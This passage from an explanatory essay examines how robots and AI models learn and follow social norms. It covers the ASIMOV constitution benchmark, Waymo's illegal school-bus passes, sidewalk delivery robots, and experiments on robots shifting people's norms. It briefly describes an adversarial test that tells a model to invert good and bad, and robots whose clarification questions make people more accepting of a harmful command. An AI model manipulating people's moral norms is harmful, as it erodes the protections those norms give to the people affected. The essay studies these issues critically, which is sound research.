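3. It writes rules that would prevent the bad outcomes, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.
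4. A program goes through the rules and adds each one to the constitution only if the existing rules don't already cover it and it doesn't conflict with them.

A model then amends the rules automatically. It invents a situation in which following a rule leads to a bad result, and rewrites the rule to deal with it. For example, the first of science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human, which would stop a robot surgeon from operating. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

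To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues created the ASIMOV benchmark, in which a model has to judge whether an instruction is undesirable. People voted on the correct answers. The researchers also ran an "adversary" version, in which they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Characters | Agreement with people, normal | Agreement, adversary | Average |
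|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules inspired by science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The top score of 84.3% is an average of both versions, so it can't be compared directly with the 83.6% that the model achieved with no constitution, which is for the normal version only. In the normal version, the best constitution in the table added about 4 points. Even that comparison favours the constitution, because the model without one had to answer a vaguer question. Constitutions helped much more when something had gone wrong with the model itself, which is a good reason to have one.

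Amendment is less reliable than the top score suggests, since it made Asimov's laws worse in both versions. It can also make a constitution very long. Sermanet and colleagues favour constitutions because people can read and edit them, but few families or care-home committees will review one of 298,000 characters, or around 50,000 words. The 32-rule version scores only 2 points lower on average and is 24 times shorter, so it seems the better choice for a home.

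The amendments are also based on problems a model imagined, not on complaints from people living with a robot. A developer could use the same method with real complaints, which would turn amendment into a form of feedback. Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend a universal constitution. One of their generated rules prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which would be a nuisance in most homes but might suit a healthcare facility. They think each organisation should collect votes from the people its robot will affect, but they left that work to others.

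### Later tests of safety

The second version of DeepMind's benchmark focuses on physical harm. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) bases many of the benchmark's questions on hospital injury reports. In one question, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot could tell her. The model has to name the likely injury, judge its likely severity, and decide whether telling her would reduce the risk.

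GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the right injury in 92% of the written cases on average. The top models scored lower, at 74%, on judging the effect of an action. When models had to point to objects that the robot could safely handle, given limits such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, they violated the limits 39% to 75% of the time. These models are now more than a year old. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 outperforms other frontier models at following safety instructions. It also stops a humanoid robot when a person comes close and resumes once the area is clear.

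Five people answered each of the injury and video questions, and Jindal and colleagues discarded the questions on which the five didn't agree enough. This makes sense for questions about poisoning, which usually have a right answer. For questions about manners or privacy, it would remove the cases in which a robot most needs to find out what a particular household wants.

A newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to this problem. Parada explains that it tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. In the hallway, asking the woman what she needs may well be better than any ranking of safety and consideration. But a robot that asks about everything would soon become tiresome, so it also has to recognise which decisions are worth asking about.

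For now, Google DeepMind does not rely on the model's judgment alone. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes layers of semantic, physical and operational safeguards, since no single layer is a perfect barrier. The model's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use it for safety-critical work, including healthcare, which would presumably exclude escorting nursing-home residents to therapy. Household use may also have to wait, since The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes such robots as still far from ready for homes.

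### A separate level for values

A household robot can use the same model to mop, talk and check house rules, but the European research project VALAWAI would divide these jobs between three levels. Abbo and Belpaeme describe the design in *Values in Social Robots*. It is inspired by a theory of how information becomes conscious in the brain. The lowest level, C0, operates the sensors and motors. The middle level, C1, combines information and carries out tasks. The top level, C2, supervises the other two and adjusts what the robot does.

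Suppose a robot starts cleaning at a convenient time and then guests arrive. C0 provides the camera image. With C1, the robot recognises the guests but would go on cleaning. With C2, it considers what the household values and postpones the job. Language models at the C2 level would interpret the situation and represent values as written descriptions, perhaps "this family does not like to be disturbed during visits".

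Supervision at a separate level gives developers a clear place to put a household's values and to check how the robot used them. But a written description of those values may not be enough, because the small models in RobotValues often recognised a value and then acted against it. Abbo and Belpaeme raise a related problem, that nobody can verify how language models reason, and are considering a formal model of values as an alternative. It would make the robot's reasoning easier to follow, much as GenEth's principle does, but somebody would have to translate the family's wishes into it.

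They also warn that language models reflect the values of only part of the world's population, and the models they tested matched Western values to different degrees. They plan to reduce this bias with further training and better instructions, then test the robot with people from varied backgrounds. The architecture is still a plan, so there is no evidence yet that residents would notice the difference.

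### Does the robot know what a rule is for?

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who study robot ethics at Tufts University, have objected that a robot can learn a norm from examples and miss the purpose behind it. A robot that has watched a hundred guests take off their shoes at the door may learn that everyone who comes in must do so, and then delay a paramedic. The residents know that the rule protects the carpet and that an emergency matters more.

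The objection is strong against a system like the one trained on MANNERS-DB, which learned scores for scenes but didn't use the raters' explanations of their answers. It is weaker against general-purpose models, because their training text is full of people explaining and arguing about rules, and probably includes discussion of paramedics, carpets and which concerns matter more.

Sermanet and colleagues got mixed results when they connected a model with a constitution to a video call. The model found no violation when asked about using a knife on a banana. When a hand was on the chopping board instead, it cited a rule against harming living things and suggested moving the hand away. But on another occasion it flagged cutting a banana as a violation of a rule protecting fragile items. It also flagged cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Applying the fragile-items rule to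 a banana misses the rule's purpose. The egg response is less clearly a mistake, since some people think it wrong to eat eggs.

Those failures involved a version of Gemini that is now several generations old, so they are poor evidence that a current model would refuse to slice fruit. A better test keeps the rule the same but changes the facts that justify it. Some of ASIMOV's questions do this. In one, a person on a riding lawnmower must choose whether to mow across a steep, slippery slope or up and down it. The program that writes the questions then adds details about the mower that are intended to reverse the right answer. A model that has only memorised the usual advice should get the altered question wrong.

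Even this tests what a model says about an action, not what a robot does. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that rule-following and yes-or-no questions don't adequately show whether a model understands hazards and makes safe decisions. Their benchmark of 1,632 samples therefore includes 540 tasks that assess safety over longer sequences of steps. RobotValues points to the same gap, because its models often identified the value an action served but did not act on it. For current models, the objection may apply less to their knowledge of a norm's purpose than to whether that knowledge affects their choices.

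A robot also can't determine from general knowledge why a particular household has a rule. Some families take off their shoes to keep the floor clean, and others do it out of respect. A plumber who wears plastic covers over his boots will satisfy the first kind of family but may not satisfy the second. Even if the robot's model was trained on descriptions of both, the robot still has to ask which reason applies in its household.

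## Robots on public streets and the people who did not choose them

People who meet a delivery robot on the sidewalk or a driverless taxi at a junction are indirect stakeholders. Unlike a family that can tell its household robot why visitors take their shoes off, they have no app or settings and often don't know whom to contact. Their feedback reaches the company through complaints, police tickets, regulators and protest. Some of it has changed how robots behave, but the channels open to anyone rarely oblige a company to act.

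### A robot on the kerb ramp

In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing Forbes Avenue in her power wheelchair. A food-delivery robot made by Starship Technologies stood motionless on the ramp up to the far sidewalk. By her account on the website of the National Center on Disability and Journalism, she was still in the road when the light turned green, and had to squeeze her way up. She posted about it on Twitter that afternoon. *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (The Pitt News, 2019) reports that the university paused its robot trial the same day.

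The robot may well have been working as its designers intended. Ackerman explained that the robots wait on the ramp until they can cross. This keeps them out of traffic, and they need the ramp because they have wheels. But a wheelchair user needs the same ramp to get off the road, so the rule put Ackerman in danger even though it protected the robot and drivers.

Starship made the repair quickly. Schackner (2019), in *After food-delivery robots were benched, Pitt tests putting them back*, reported on 1 November that testing had resumed the week before. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* adds that Starship had adjusted its software first, and that the full service started in January. Showing that the ramps stayed clear would have required a count of blocked ramps before and after the change. Few people need the ramp at any given moment, so a month without complaints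 would prove little.

Earlier feedback had achieved less. The Spoon reports that another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, said one of the robots had blocked her on a sidewalk earlier that month, but the robots were still running when Ackerman encountered one. In August a neighbourhood planning group had hosted a meeting where residents could raise concerns with Starship's staff, but the group had no say over the robots. Its representative told TribLive, "We don't have any responsibility for those robots."

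Most encounters go more smoothly, largely because pedestrians accommodate the robots. Hannah Pelikan, Stuart Reeves and Marina Cantarutti studied video recordings of robots on public streets for *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (2024). They found that people mostly ignored the robots or made small adjustments in passing, and that this unnoticed work let the robots through. This is a problem for a robot that learns from its own trips, because when a pedestrian steps aside, the log shows a clear path and an on-time delivery. Ackerman couldn't step aside, and her encounter is one of the few that produced any feedback.

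### Thousands of signatures in Chicago

Chicago's city council approved a trial of sidewalk robots in 2022. Coco Robotics arrived in 2024 and Serve Robotics in September 2025, according to Audacy. A person watches every Coco robot remotely, while Serve's robots largely drive themselves. Both companies told CBS News that their robots go no faster than 5 miles per hour and slow down near pedestrians.

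By 17 February 2026, more than 3,600 people had signed the petition *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots*. They asked the city to pause the delivery robot programme until it had released its findings on safety and disability access, held a public hearing and set clear rules. In ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries*, a campaigner describes reports of collisions with people, pets and cyclists. A spokesman for the robot company Serve replied that a robot carries one three-thousandth of a car's kinetic energy. In Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), the company also argues that cars make about 90% of local deliveries and that replacing them with its robots makes streets safer.

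The argument that replacing cars with robots lowers total risk is reasonable for the city as a whole, but the change also moves some of the risk from the road to the sidewalk. A cyclist may be safer while someone with a white cane is less safe, so a lower total risk doesn't settle whether the robots are acceptable to the people who now have to share the sidewalk with them.

It is also hard to tell how often the robots cause harm. The city's permit requires companies to report injuries, but they can report only the ones they know about. The Chicago Tribune (2026) reported on a 33-year-old man who said he tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus, and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve's representative said the man "simply walked away" with no visible marks, though the company later processed a claim for him. A report based on the robot's video might have recorded no injury.

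Counts of complaints are also hard to interpret. The alderman for the ward where the trial began told Axios that he had received only "a handful of questions". Perhaps most people there don't mind the robots, or perhaps they step aside without writing to him. The petition has the opposite weakness, because people who like the robots had nothing to sign. According to city records cited by the Tribune, three Serve robots ended up "flipped" in December, one during a delivery. This is feedback too, but a robot can detect only that it is upside down, not what the person who flipped it objected to.

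One alderman, Daniel La Spata, held a public meeting and surveyed his ward before deciding whether delivery robot companies could expand there. Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026) reports that he refused, but that the companies' existing limited service continued. The residents therefore influenced where additional robots could go, but their answers didn't change how the existing robots wait, pass or yield.

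### Nineteen school buses

The best-documented feedback loop on a public street involves Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis, and the school district of Austin, Texas. Drivers there must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until it has finished loading or unloading children, but some Waymos stopped and then drove on before it had finished.

The district discovered the illegal passes through cameras it had fitted to all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. None of the bus drivers had reported a Waymo. The district's police reviewed the recordings only after a Waymo had passed a school bus in Atlanta, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

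Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator:

1. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.
2. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which most cars had by mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do.
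3. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now calculate that it was in the way of the bus.
4. It then drove on to clear the way, past the flashing lights.

The cars passed school buses because a rule that served courtesy and traffic flow combined with a new way of predicting other vehicles, not because anyone had programmed them to. After the fix, moving out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. In Gerdes and Thornton's terms, this moved the duty to stay stopped part of the way from a cost towards a constraint.

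Waymo decided on the repair on 30 October and installed it on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it assured Austin ISD that updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in a letter titled *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five more violations had followed. In one, a student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when buses run, 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and 3 to 7 in the afternoon, until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

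Combining the letter with later counts from School Transportation News and The Texas Tribune (2026) gives a rough before-and-after comparison:

| Period | New violations | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| Start of school year to 20 November 2025 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 20 November to mid-January 2026 | 5 | About 0.6 |
| Mid-January to early March | 1 | About 0.1 |

The totals could be off by one or two, because the Tribune counted tickets rather than violations, and Education Week (2026) reported 23 in January while School Transportation News reported 24.

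Violations fell by more than half after the November update, but the second period includes Thanksgiving and Christmas. If schools were closed for three of its eight weeks, the rate was about one violation per school week. At the old rate, five school weeks would have brought seven or eight violations, and chance would produce five or fewer about one time in four. The fall after mid-January is much too large to be chance, since the district issued one ticket where the old rate would have produced 11 or 12 violations. Something reduced violations, but these numbers don't show whether it was the November update or something Waymo did later. They also don't account for how many Waymos were on the road at bus times.

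One of the January violations had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reconstructs it. On 12 January an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had been right to stop and the assistant's answer was wrong, so referring uncertain cases to a person, which seems safer than letting a robot guess, can also lead to a violation.

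Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 cars, all of which already had the new software, so the filing changed nothing on the road, but it put the cause on public record. In the filing, Waymo linked only 12 tickets to this fault, fewer than the 19 violations in the district's letter, which suggests that there were other faults. Meanwhile the district had lent Waymo seven buses, a car park and its staff for four hours of tests, but two or three more violations followed.

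Almost a year after the update, the regulator began to examine whether it had been enough. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) dates the investigation to 6 November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that it covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents came after the remedy was complete. The district's own count does not show most incidents coming after the remedy, so the regulator is presumably including other reports. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one more violation in Austin, on 25 March. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has had no school-bus tickets since March, which, if true, means the cars improved but took most of a school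 year to do so.

### What drivers do and what people expect

Waymo and the district judged the cars by different standards. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company says it believes the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The district wanted a guarantee that the cars would obey the law.

Human drivers illegally pass Austin's school buses about 7,000 times a year, down from at least 10,000 before the cameras. On 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo, four of them before it moved. But a community norm is what people expect of drivers, and hardly anyone would defend driving past a bus while children are getting on. By contrast, many drivers roll slowly through an empty junction and accept it when others do. The August release made the cars readier to move off,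 which arguably brought them closer to what local drivers do, but not to what the community expects. A designer who wants to follow custom where it departs from the law should therefore ask the people exposed to the behaviour whether they accept it. Drivers waiting behind a stopped Waymo may well want it to be more assertive, but a child crossing in front of it has more at stake.

The district also expected a driver to learn from a ticket. About 98% of the people who got one in the first semester did not get another, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. "The Waymos were not learning", the district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, told the Tribune. The comparison is slightly unfair because it treats a whole fleet as one driver, and a fleet meets far more school buses than one person does. But a single company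 received all the Waymo tickets and controlled the software in every car.

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than this episode suggests. The company told The Independent that its cars have a twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers do. Collisions also seem rare in Austin. According to The Texas Tribune, the city recorded two involving a self-driving car in 2024, and federal figures show fewer than two dozen, while the surrounding county had 15,872 crashes of all kinds. Those counts aren't adjusted for the small share of cars on the road that were driverless. No Waymo has hit a child in the Austin bus incidents, but one struck a child near a school in California in January 2026, causing minor injuries.

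These figures are compatible with the district's complaint. Encounters with stopped school buses are a tiny share of a taxi's driving, so a fault there would barely affect the average, even if it made the cars worse than careful human drivers in those encounters. The average should carry a lot of weight in deciding whether to allow driverless taxis at all, but it is of little use in deciding whether they should drive past schools at eight in the morning.

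### California takes the freeways away

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymos had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department said that cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit on Highway 101.

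The restriction applies to both of Waymo's state permits, for commercial service and for driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The company had now halted freeway rides in California twice that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

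Here custom and law agreed, since human drivers are also expected to stay behind a line of patrol cars. But workers with cones and officers with flashing lights create rules that last only an hour or so, which a car can't learn from months of local driving. It has to recognise that somebody has just made a rule and has the authority to do so.

### Who can use each channel

The channels in these cases differ in how open they are and in what they can make a company do:

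| Channel | Who can use it | Speed in these cases | Does it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the company | Anyone who knows which company to contact | Serve says it answers every email | No |
| Public protest | Anyone, but it needs an audience | Hours in Pittsburgh, months in Chicago | No, but it can move officials who have power |
| Police ticket | Police, here with the district's cameras | Weeks | Only to pay the fine |
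| Federal recall | The company or the regulator | Eight weeks from investigation to recall, eleven months more to a review | Yes, to provide a remedy |
| Permit restriction | The authority that issues the permit | Immediate, but only after repeated incidents | Yes |

Channels that more people can use generally bind the company less. The tickets fall in between. St-Pierre puts them at $300 each, so 25 would come to $7,500, and the Tribune reports that Waymo paid every one on time. That amount gives a company of Waymo's size little reason to redesign anything.

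A city's power over robots also depends on where it is. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017. Austin could keep a log of problems, which had reached 230 entries by March 2026, and share its knowledge of local streets with the companies, but it could not do what California did. Its city government had less power over driverless taxis than the Chicago alderman had over delivery robots.

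### The case for central updates

Companies have a good argument for handling feedback themselves, because an update corrects every car while a ticket corrects only one human driver. Waymo installed its school-bus repair on more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, without requiring owners to visit a garage. The company can also combine reports from Atlanta and Austin to find a cause that neither district could have found alone. A city that wrote its own rules for the software might fix its local problem and cause another, much as the August release did. According to St-Pierre, Waymo also supports further discussion of how recall procedures should work for software that companies can keep updating.

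But a central update spreads mistakes as efficiently as corrections. The August release reached most of the fleet before anyone knew how the cars would behave around a school bus. The people outside the cars had no warning that thousands of vehicles were about to behave differently, and no part in deciding whether the new version was good enough.

Critics of this arrangement can draw on *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), a paper on town planning in which Sherry Arnstein ranked ways of involving the public by how much power they give people. She put informing and consulting people in the middle and called them tokenism, because those in charge can listen to everyone and still do as they planned. The meeting in Pittsburgh fits this description. Austin's school district supplied video, a legal analysis and seven buses, more than most participants could, and it still couldn't get the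 cars off the road for eight hours a day.

Participation can change things even when the participants have no power. Ackerman's complaint led to new software, and the district's videos gave federal investigators much of their evidence. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) shows that an official at the regulator asked Waymo, four days after the district's letter, whether it had stopped driving at bus times. Feedback seems to work well when the company already wants to fix the problem and lacks information, but badly when the remedy costs money, as a daily halt during the school run would have.

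Waymo has accepted a temporary limit in another case. When some of its cars drove into standing water on faster roads, it restricted where they could go in bad weather while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to an NHTSA recall notice. The district had asked for a similar limit until the repair worked.

A permit could make that the rule. It might require a company to stop driving during school bus hours once cameras on the buses had recorded, say, three violations in a month, and to resume only after a successful test with real buses. The district's cameras would suit this because they don't depend on the company's data or on a child complaining. Texas could have required something similar when it introduced state authorisation at the end of May 2026. Its conditions include a written statement from the company that its cars can obey traffic law.

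## Experiments in which robots change people's norms

Pedestrians usually make room for a delivery robot. Suppose that after a few years people also come to believe that they ought to. Complaints stop, and people surveyed say the robots behave as they should. The robots still behave as they did when they arrived, but people have changed their norm to fit them.

If robots can change people's norms, a community's feedback can show growing agreement with a robot even if the robot has moved away from, or never served, the norms the community started with. A few experiments suggest that robots can change norms, at least briefly and on small matters.

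### Asking which computer to knock over

Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams of the Colorado School of Mines studied a fault in how robots handle ambiguous commands. If someone asks for the cup and there are two, a robot should ask which one. Dialogue software typically produced such questions as soon as it detected the ambiguity, before any moral check. A robot told to punch Sean would ask which Sean, even if it was programmed not to punch anyone.

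If a robot is told to punch Sean and asks which Sean is meant, listeners tend to take the question as agreement. Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, explain that people in a cooperative conversation are expected to ask only for information they need. The robot would need to know which Sean only if it were prepared to punch him.

*A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues* (Williams, Jackson and Lockshin, 2018) reports the earliest experiment. Online, 47 people imagined a robot in front of two important laboratory computers and rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). They then imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and hearing it ask which one. When they answered the question again, their average rating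 rose from 2.4 to 3.8. But everyone read the same dialogue, so some of the rise could have come from answering the same question twice.

In *Robot*, Jackson and Williams (2018) added a control group. Of 60 new participants, 31 read about a robot that asked which computer to destroy, and 29 read about one that asked which computer to inspect. Ratings again rose more among those who read the question about destroying a computer.

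For the main experiment, Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, replaced the text with videos of a real Pepper robot:

1. Everyone watched a person ask Pepper whether a colleague's experiment was still running. Pepper pointed to a computer and said it had been running all night, which showed that the computers mattered.
2. Participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it.
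3. Half of them then saw the person ask Pepper to inspect the computer, and the other half saw the person ask Pepper to knock it over. In both videos, Pepper asked whether to do this to the one on the left or the one on the right.
4. Everyone gave the two ratings again.

The analysis covers 58 people, 29 in each group. Participants' own ratings rose by about one standard deviation more (plausible range 0.5 to 1.6) in the "knock over" group than in the "inspect" group, which is a large effect. The data were about 310 times as likely if the groups differed as if they did not. Participants' ratings of what the robot would consider permissible shifted by a similar amount.

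Jackson and Williams also checked how well the result agreed with their earlier text experiment. The effect sizes that the earlier data had made plausible predicted participants' own ratings in the new experiment about 2,100 times better than assuming no effect did. This is strong support, although the same laboratory ran both experiments and the second differed from the first by using a video, a visible robot and a different misdeed.

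The two groups heard different requests as well as different questions, which remains a problem. When somebody in a laboratory calmly asks a robot to knock over a computer, viewers may conclude that the computer is broken or no longer needed. The request could therefore have changed the ratings even if the robot had no effect.

The 2022 experiment helps with this, although its main purpose was to test a remedy. In the new software, the robot simulates each possible meaning of a command before it replies. If several meanings are permissible, it asks which of those the person intended. If only one is permissible, it says so and carries it out. If none is, it explains why it can't comply. Eighty people watched a person ask Pepper to steal the cash box. In one video, Pepper asked whether to steal the green box or the red one, and in the other it replied that stealing either was forbidden.

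Both videos showed the same request, so only Pepper's reply could explain a difference in the ratings. People who saw it refuse thought it less permissible for the robot to comply. The data were about 19 times as likely if this difference was real as if there was no difference. This evidence is weaker than in 2019, but it suggests that the person's request is not the whole explanation. Jackson and Williams had no ratings from before the video, so they can't tell whether the question weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal strengthened it.

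All these changes come from answers that people gave within minutes of reading or watching something. Nobody tested whether the effect lasted until the next day, or whether any participant became more willing to damage a computer. The participants may also have changed their minds about the facts rather than the norm. Someone who infers that the computer is worthless can still believe that damaging valuable equipment is wrong.

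Robots that run on general-purpose models may make this mistake less often, because the same model can interpret a command and judge whether to follow it. But the experiments suggest that a robot can influence a norm without arguing for it. Refusing commands as a remedy also influences people, because it shows them what the robot's designers have forbidden.

### Manners for a snack robot

Lasting changes are easier to see in a workplace. In 2011 Min Kyung Lee, who later led the food-donation project, and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University ran a four-month snack service on one floor of a university office building. Twenty-one employees and graduate students ordered fruit or sweets online, and a talking robot called Snackbot brought the snacks to their doors. Each person could use the service for two months and met the robot nine times on average. A hidden operator chose the robot's lines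 from prepared scripts.

In *Personalization in HRI* (Lee, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2012), the robot made small talk with all 21 people. With nine of them, it also began to refer to their shared history, usually after four meetings. It might mention how often someone had ordered a snack, say that it had missed somebody who was out, or apologise for how often it had broken down in front of them. The researchers assigned these remarks by hallway because neighbours could overhear each other's visits.

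People who heard the personal remarks told the robot more about themselves and were more willing to do what it asked, such as suggest stops for a building tour or join it in a neck stretch. One person gave it a battery as a present. However, they were no more satisfied with the service than the others, and one was embarrassed when the robot commented on their liking for peanut butter cups. The personalised robot also spoke once or twice more per visit, which may explain part of its influence.

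The robot also affected colleagues in ways the researchers had not planned. *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2012) reports that people learned how to treat the robot by watching one another. One woman used to take her snack while the robot was still talking and tell it to go away. After hearing a colleague say a proper goodbye to it, she thought she should be nicer, and the recordings show that she became more polite. Another participant told the robot that somebody would probably program its tour route. An officemate objected that this had "made Snackbot feel bad", and the participant apologised to the robot on its next visit.

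Over time, fewer people took their snack before the robot invited them to. This norm suited the software better than the people, since the scripts left no easy way to cut a conversation short. One man described trying to take his cookie from a robot that had frozen, and said colleagues asked why he was stealing from it. If the researchers had judged how well the robot fitted in by counting interruptions, it would have seemed to improve, even though the employees had adapted and its scripts were no easier to interrupt.

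The personal remarks also led people to compare how the robot treated them. One participant felt "a little jealous" when the robot praised a colleague for always being in her office. Her neighbours had decided that the robot had a crush on her, because it visited her first and seemed to talk to her longest. The logs show that it spoke no more words to her than to anyone else. But the visits also brought people together. In one hallway, people who had mostly kept to themselves began to gather and laugh on what they called "Snackbot days".

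The study gives good evidence of how a norm can spread among colleagues, but weaker evidence of what caused it. Lee and colleagues had no comparison floor without a robot. People who heard no personal remarks were also polite and socialised, so jealousy is the only effect on colleagues that the researchers link closely to personalisation. The snacks were free, the robot recorded everyone, and all the participants belonged to a computer science school. Five of the 21 participants thought that socialising with a machine was pointless, so not everyone on the floor accepted the new manners.

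### When two robots disagree with you

A robot that seems to understand human values might be more persuasive than one that doesn't. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 17 students and researchers at Ghent University. Each participant sat between two Furhat robots, which are heads with projected faces, and chose which of two words better described a set of pictures. Sixty other people had judged the sets beforehand, and the researchers kept those for which both words fitted about equally well. After each choice, both robots gave their own answers aloud, and the participant could keep or change the original choice.

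Between rounds, the robots described other pictures. When they were shown a parent and child, one robot said how wonderful it is to have someone taking care of you, and the other said it liked the pastel colours. Fourteen of the 17 participants correctly identified the first robot as the value-aware one. They also rated it more loyal and looked at it slightly more while it was speaking.

Working back from the percentages that Pusceddu and colleagues report gives these counts:

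| Who disagreed with the participant | Trials | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither robot | 87 | 0 |
| Only the value-aware robot | 106 | 3 (2.8%) |
| Only the other robot | 98 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Both robots | 66 | 15 (22.7%) |

People did not follow the value-aware robot significantly more than the other one. The comparison is based on three changes against one, so it can't rule out a moderate difference, but it doesn't support the idea that sounding thoughtful makes a robot more influential. Being outnumbered had a much clearer effect. People also took longer to settle on a final answer when both robots disagreed with them than when only one did.

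When two words fit equally well, it can be sensible to give weight to two other opinions, so changing an answer doesn't always mean giving in to pressure. The experiment had no group in which the other opinions came from people, and it didn't test whether participants privately changed their minds. People conformed to groups of robots in some earlier experiments but not in others.

If the effect is real, it matters for homes and hospitals with several robots. Two robots running the same general-purpose model may well agree because they share the same training. A resident who hears the same view from both might treat it as two independent opinions when it is closer to one.

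### Meeting at 80 centimetres

Kiwi's update rule moved only the robot's estimate. A small extension lets the community move too. Let r be what the robot does and c what the community thinks it should do. In every round, the robot closes a fraction a of the gap between them, and the community closes a fraction b:

new r = r + a × (c − r)

new c = c + b × (r − c)

Suppose a care-home robot passes people at a distance of 40 centimetres, and residents think it should leave 100. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the rounds go like this:

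1. The gap is 60 centimetres. The robot moves out by 12, to 52, and residents come to accept 6 less, or 94.
2. The gap is now 42. The robot moves to 60.4 and the residents to 89.8.
3. The gap is 29.4. The robot moves to about 66.3 and the residents to about 86.9.

Each round leaves 1 − a − b, or 70%, of the previous gap. After ten rounds less than 2 centimetres remain, and the two sides are closing in on 80 centimetres. To find this point without going through the rounds, note that the robot always moves a/b times as far as the community, here twice as far. It therefore covers two thirds of the original 60 centimetres, and the residents cover the other third. In general, they meet at

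(a × starting c + b × starting r) / (a + b)

which here is (0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 40) / 0.3 = 80.

Only the ratio of the two speeds affects where they meet. If both halve, the robot and the residents still end up at 80, but take longer to get there. Other ratios give very different results:

| Robot's speed (a) | Community's speed (b) | Final distance | How far residents' norm moved |
|---|---|---|---|
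| 0.2 | 0 | 100 cm | 0 cm |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 80 cm | 20 cm |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 60 cm | 40 cm |
| 0 | 0.1 | 40 cm | 60 cm |

The final gap between the robot and current norms is zero in every row, so measuring only that gap would give all four robots a perfect score, including the one in the bottom row, which never learned. Snackbot, with its scripted manners, comes closest to that robot. The model also gives a reason to prefer robots that learn quickly, since people have to adjust more when a robot learns slowly.

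In real communities, people don't share one norm or change it at a constant speed, and some can't adjust much. A resident with a walking frame may need the full metre however long the robot has been there. If everyone else comes to accept less, the average distance falls and the robot adopts it, leaving that resident worse off than when the robot started learning.

### Value-norm equilibrium

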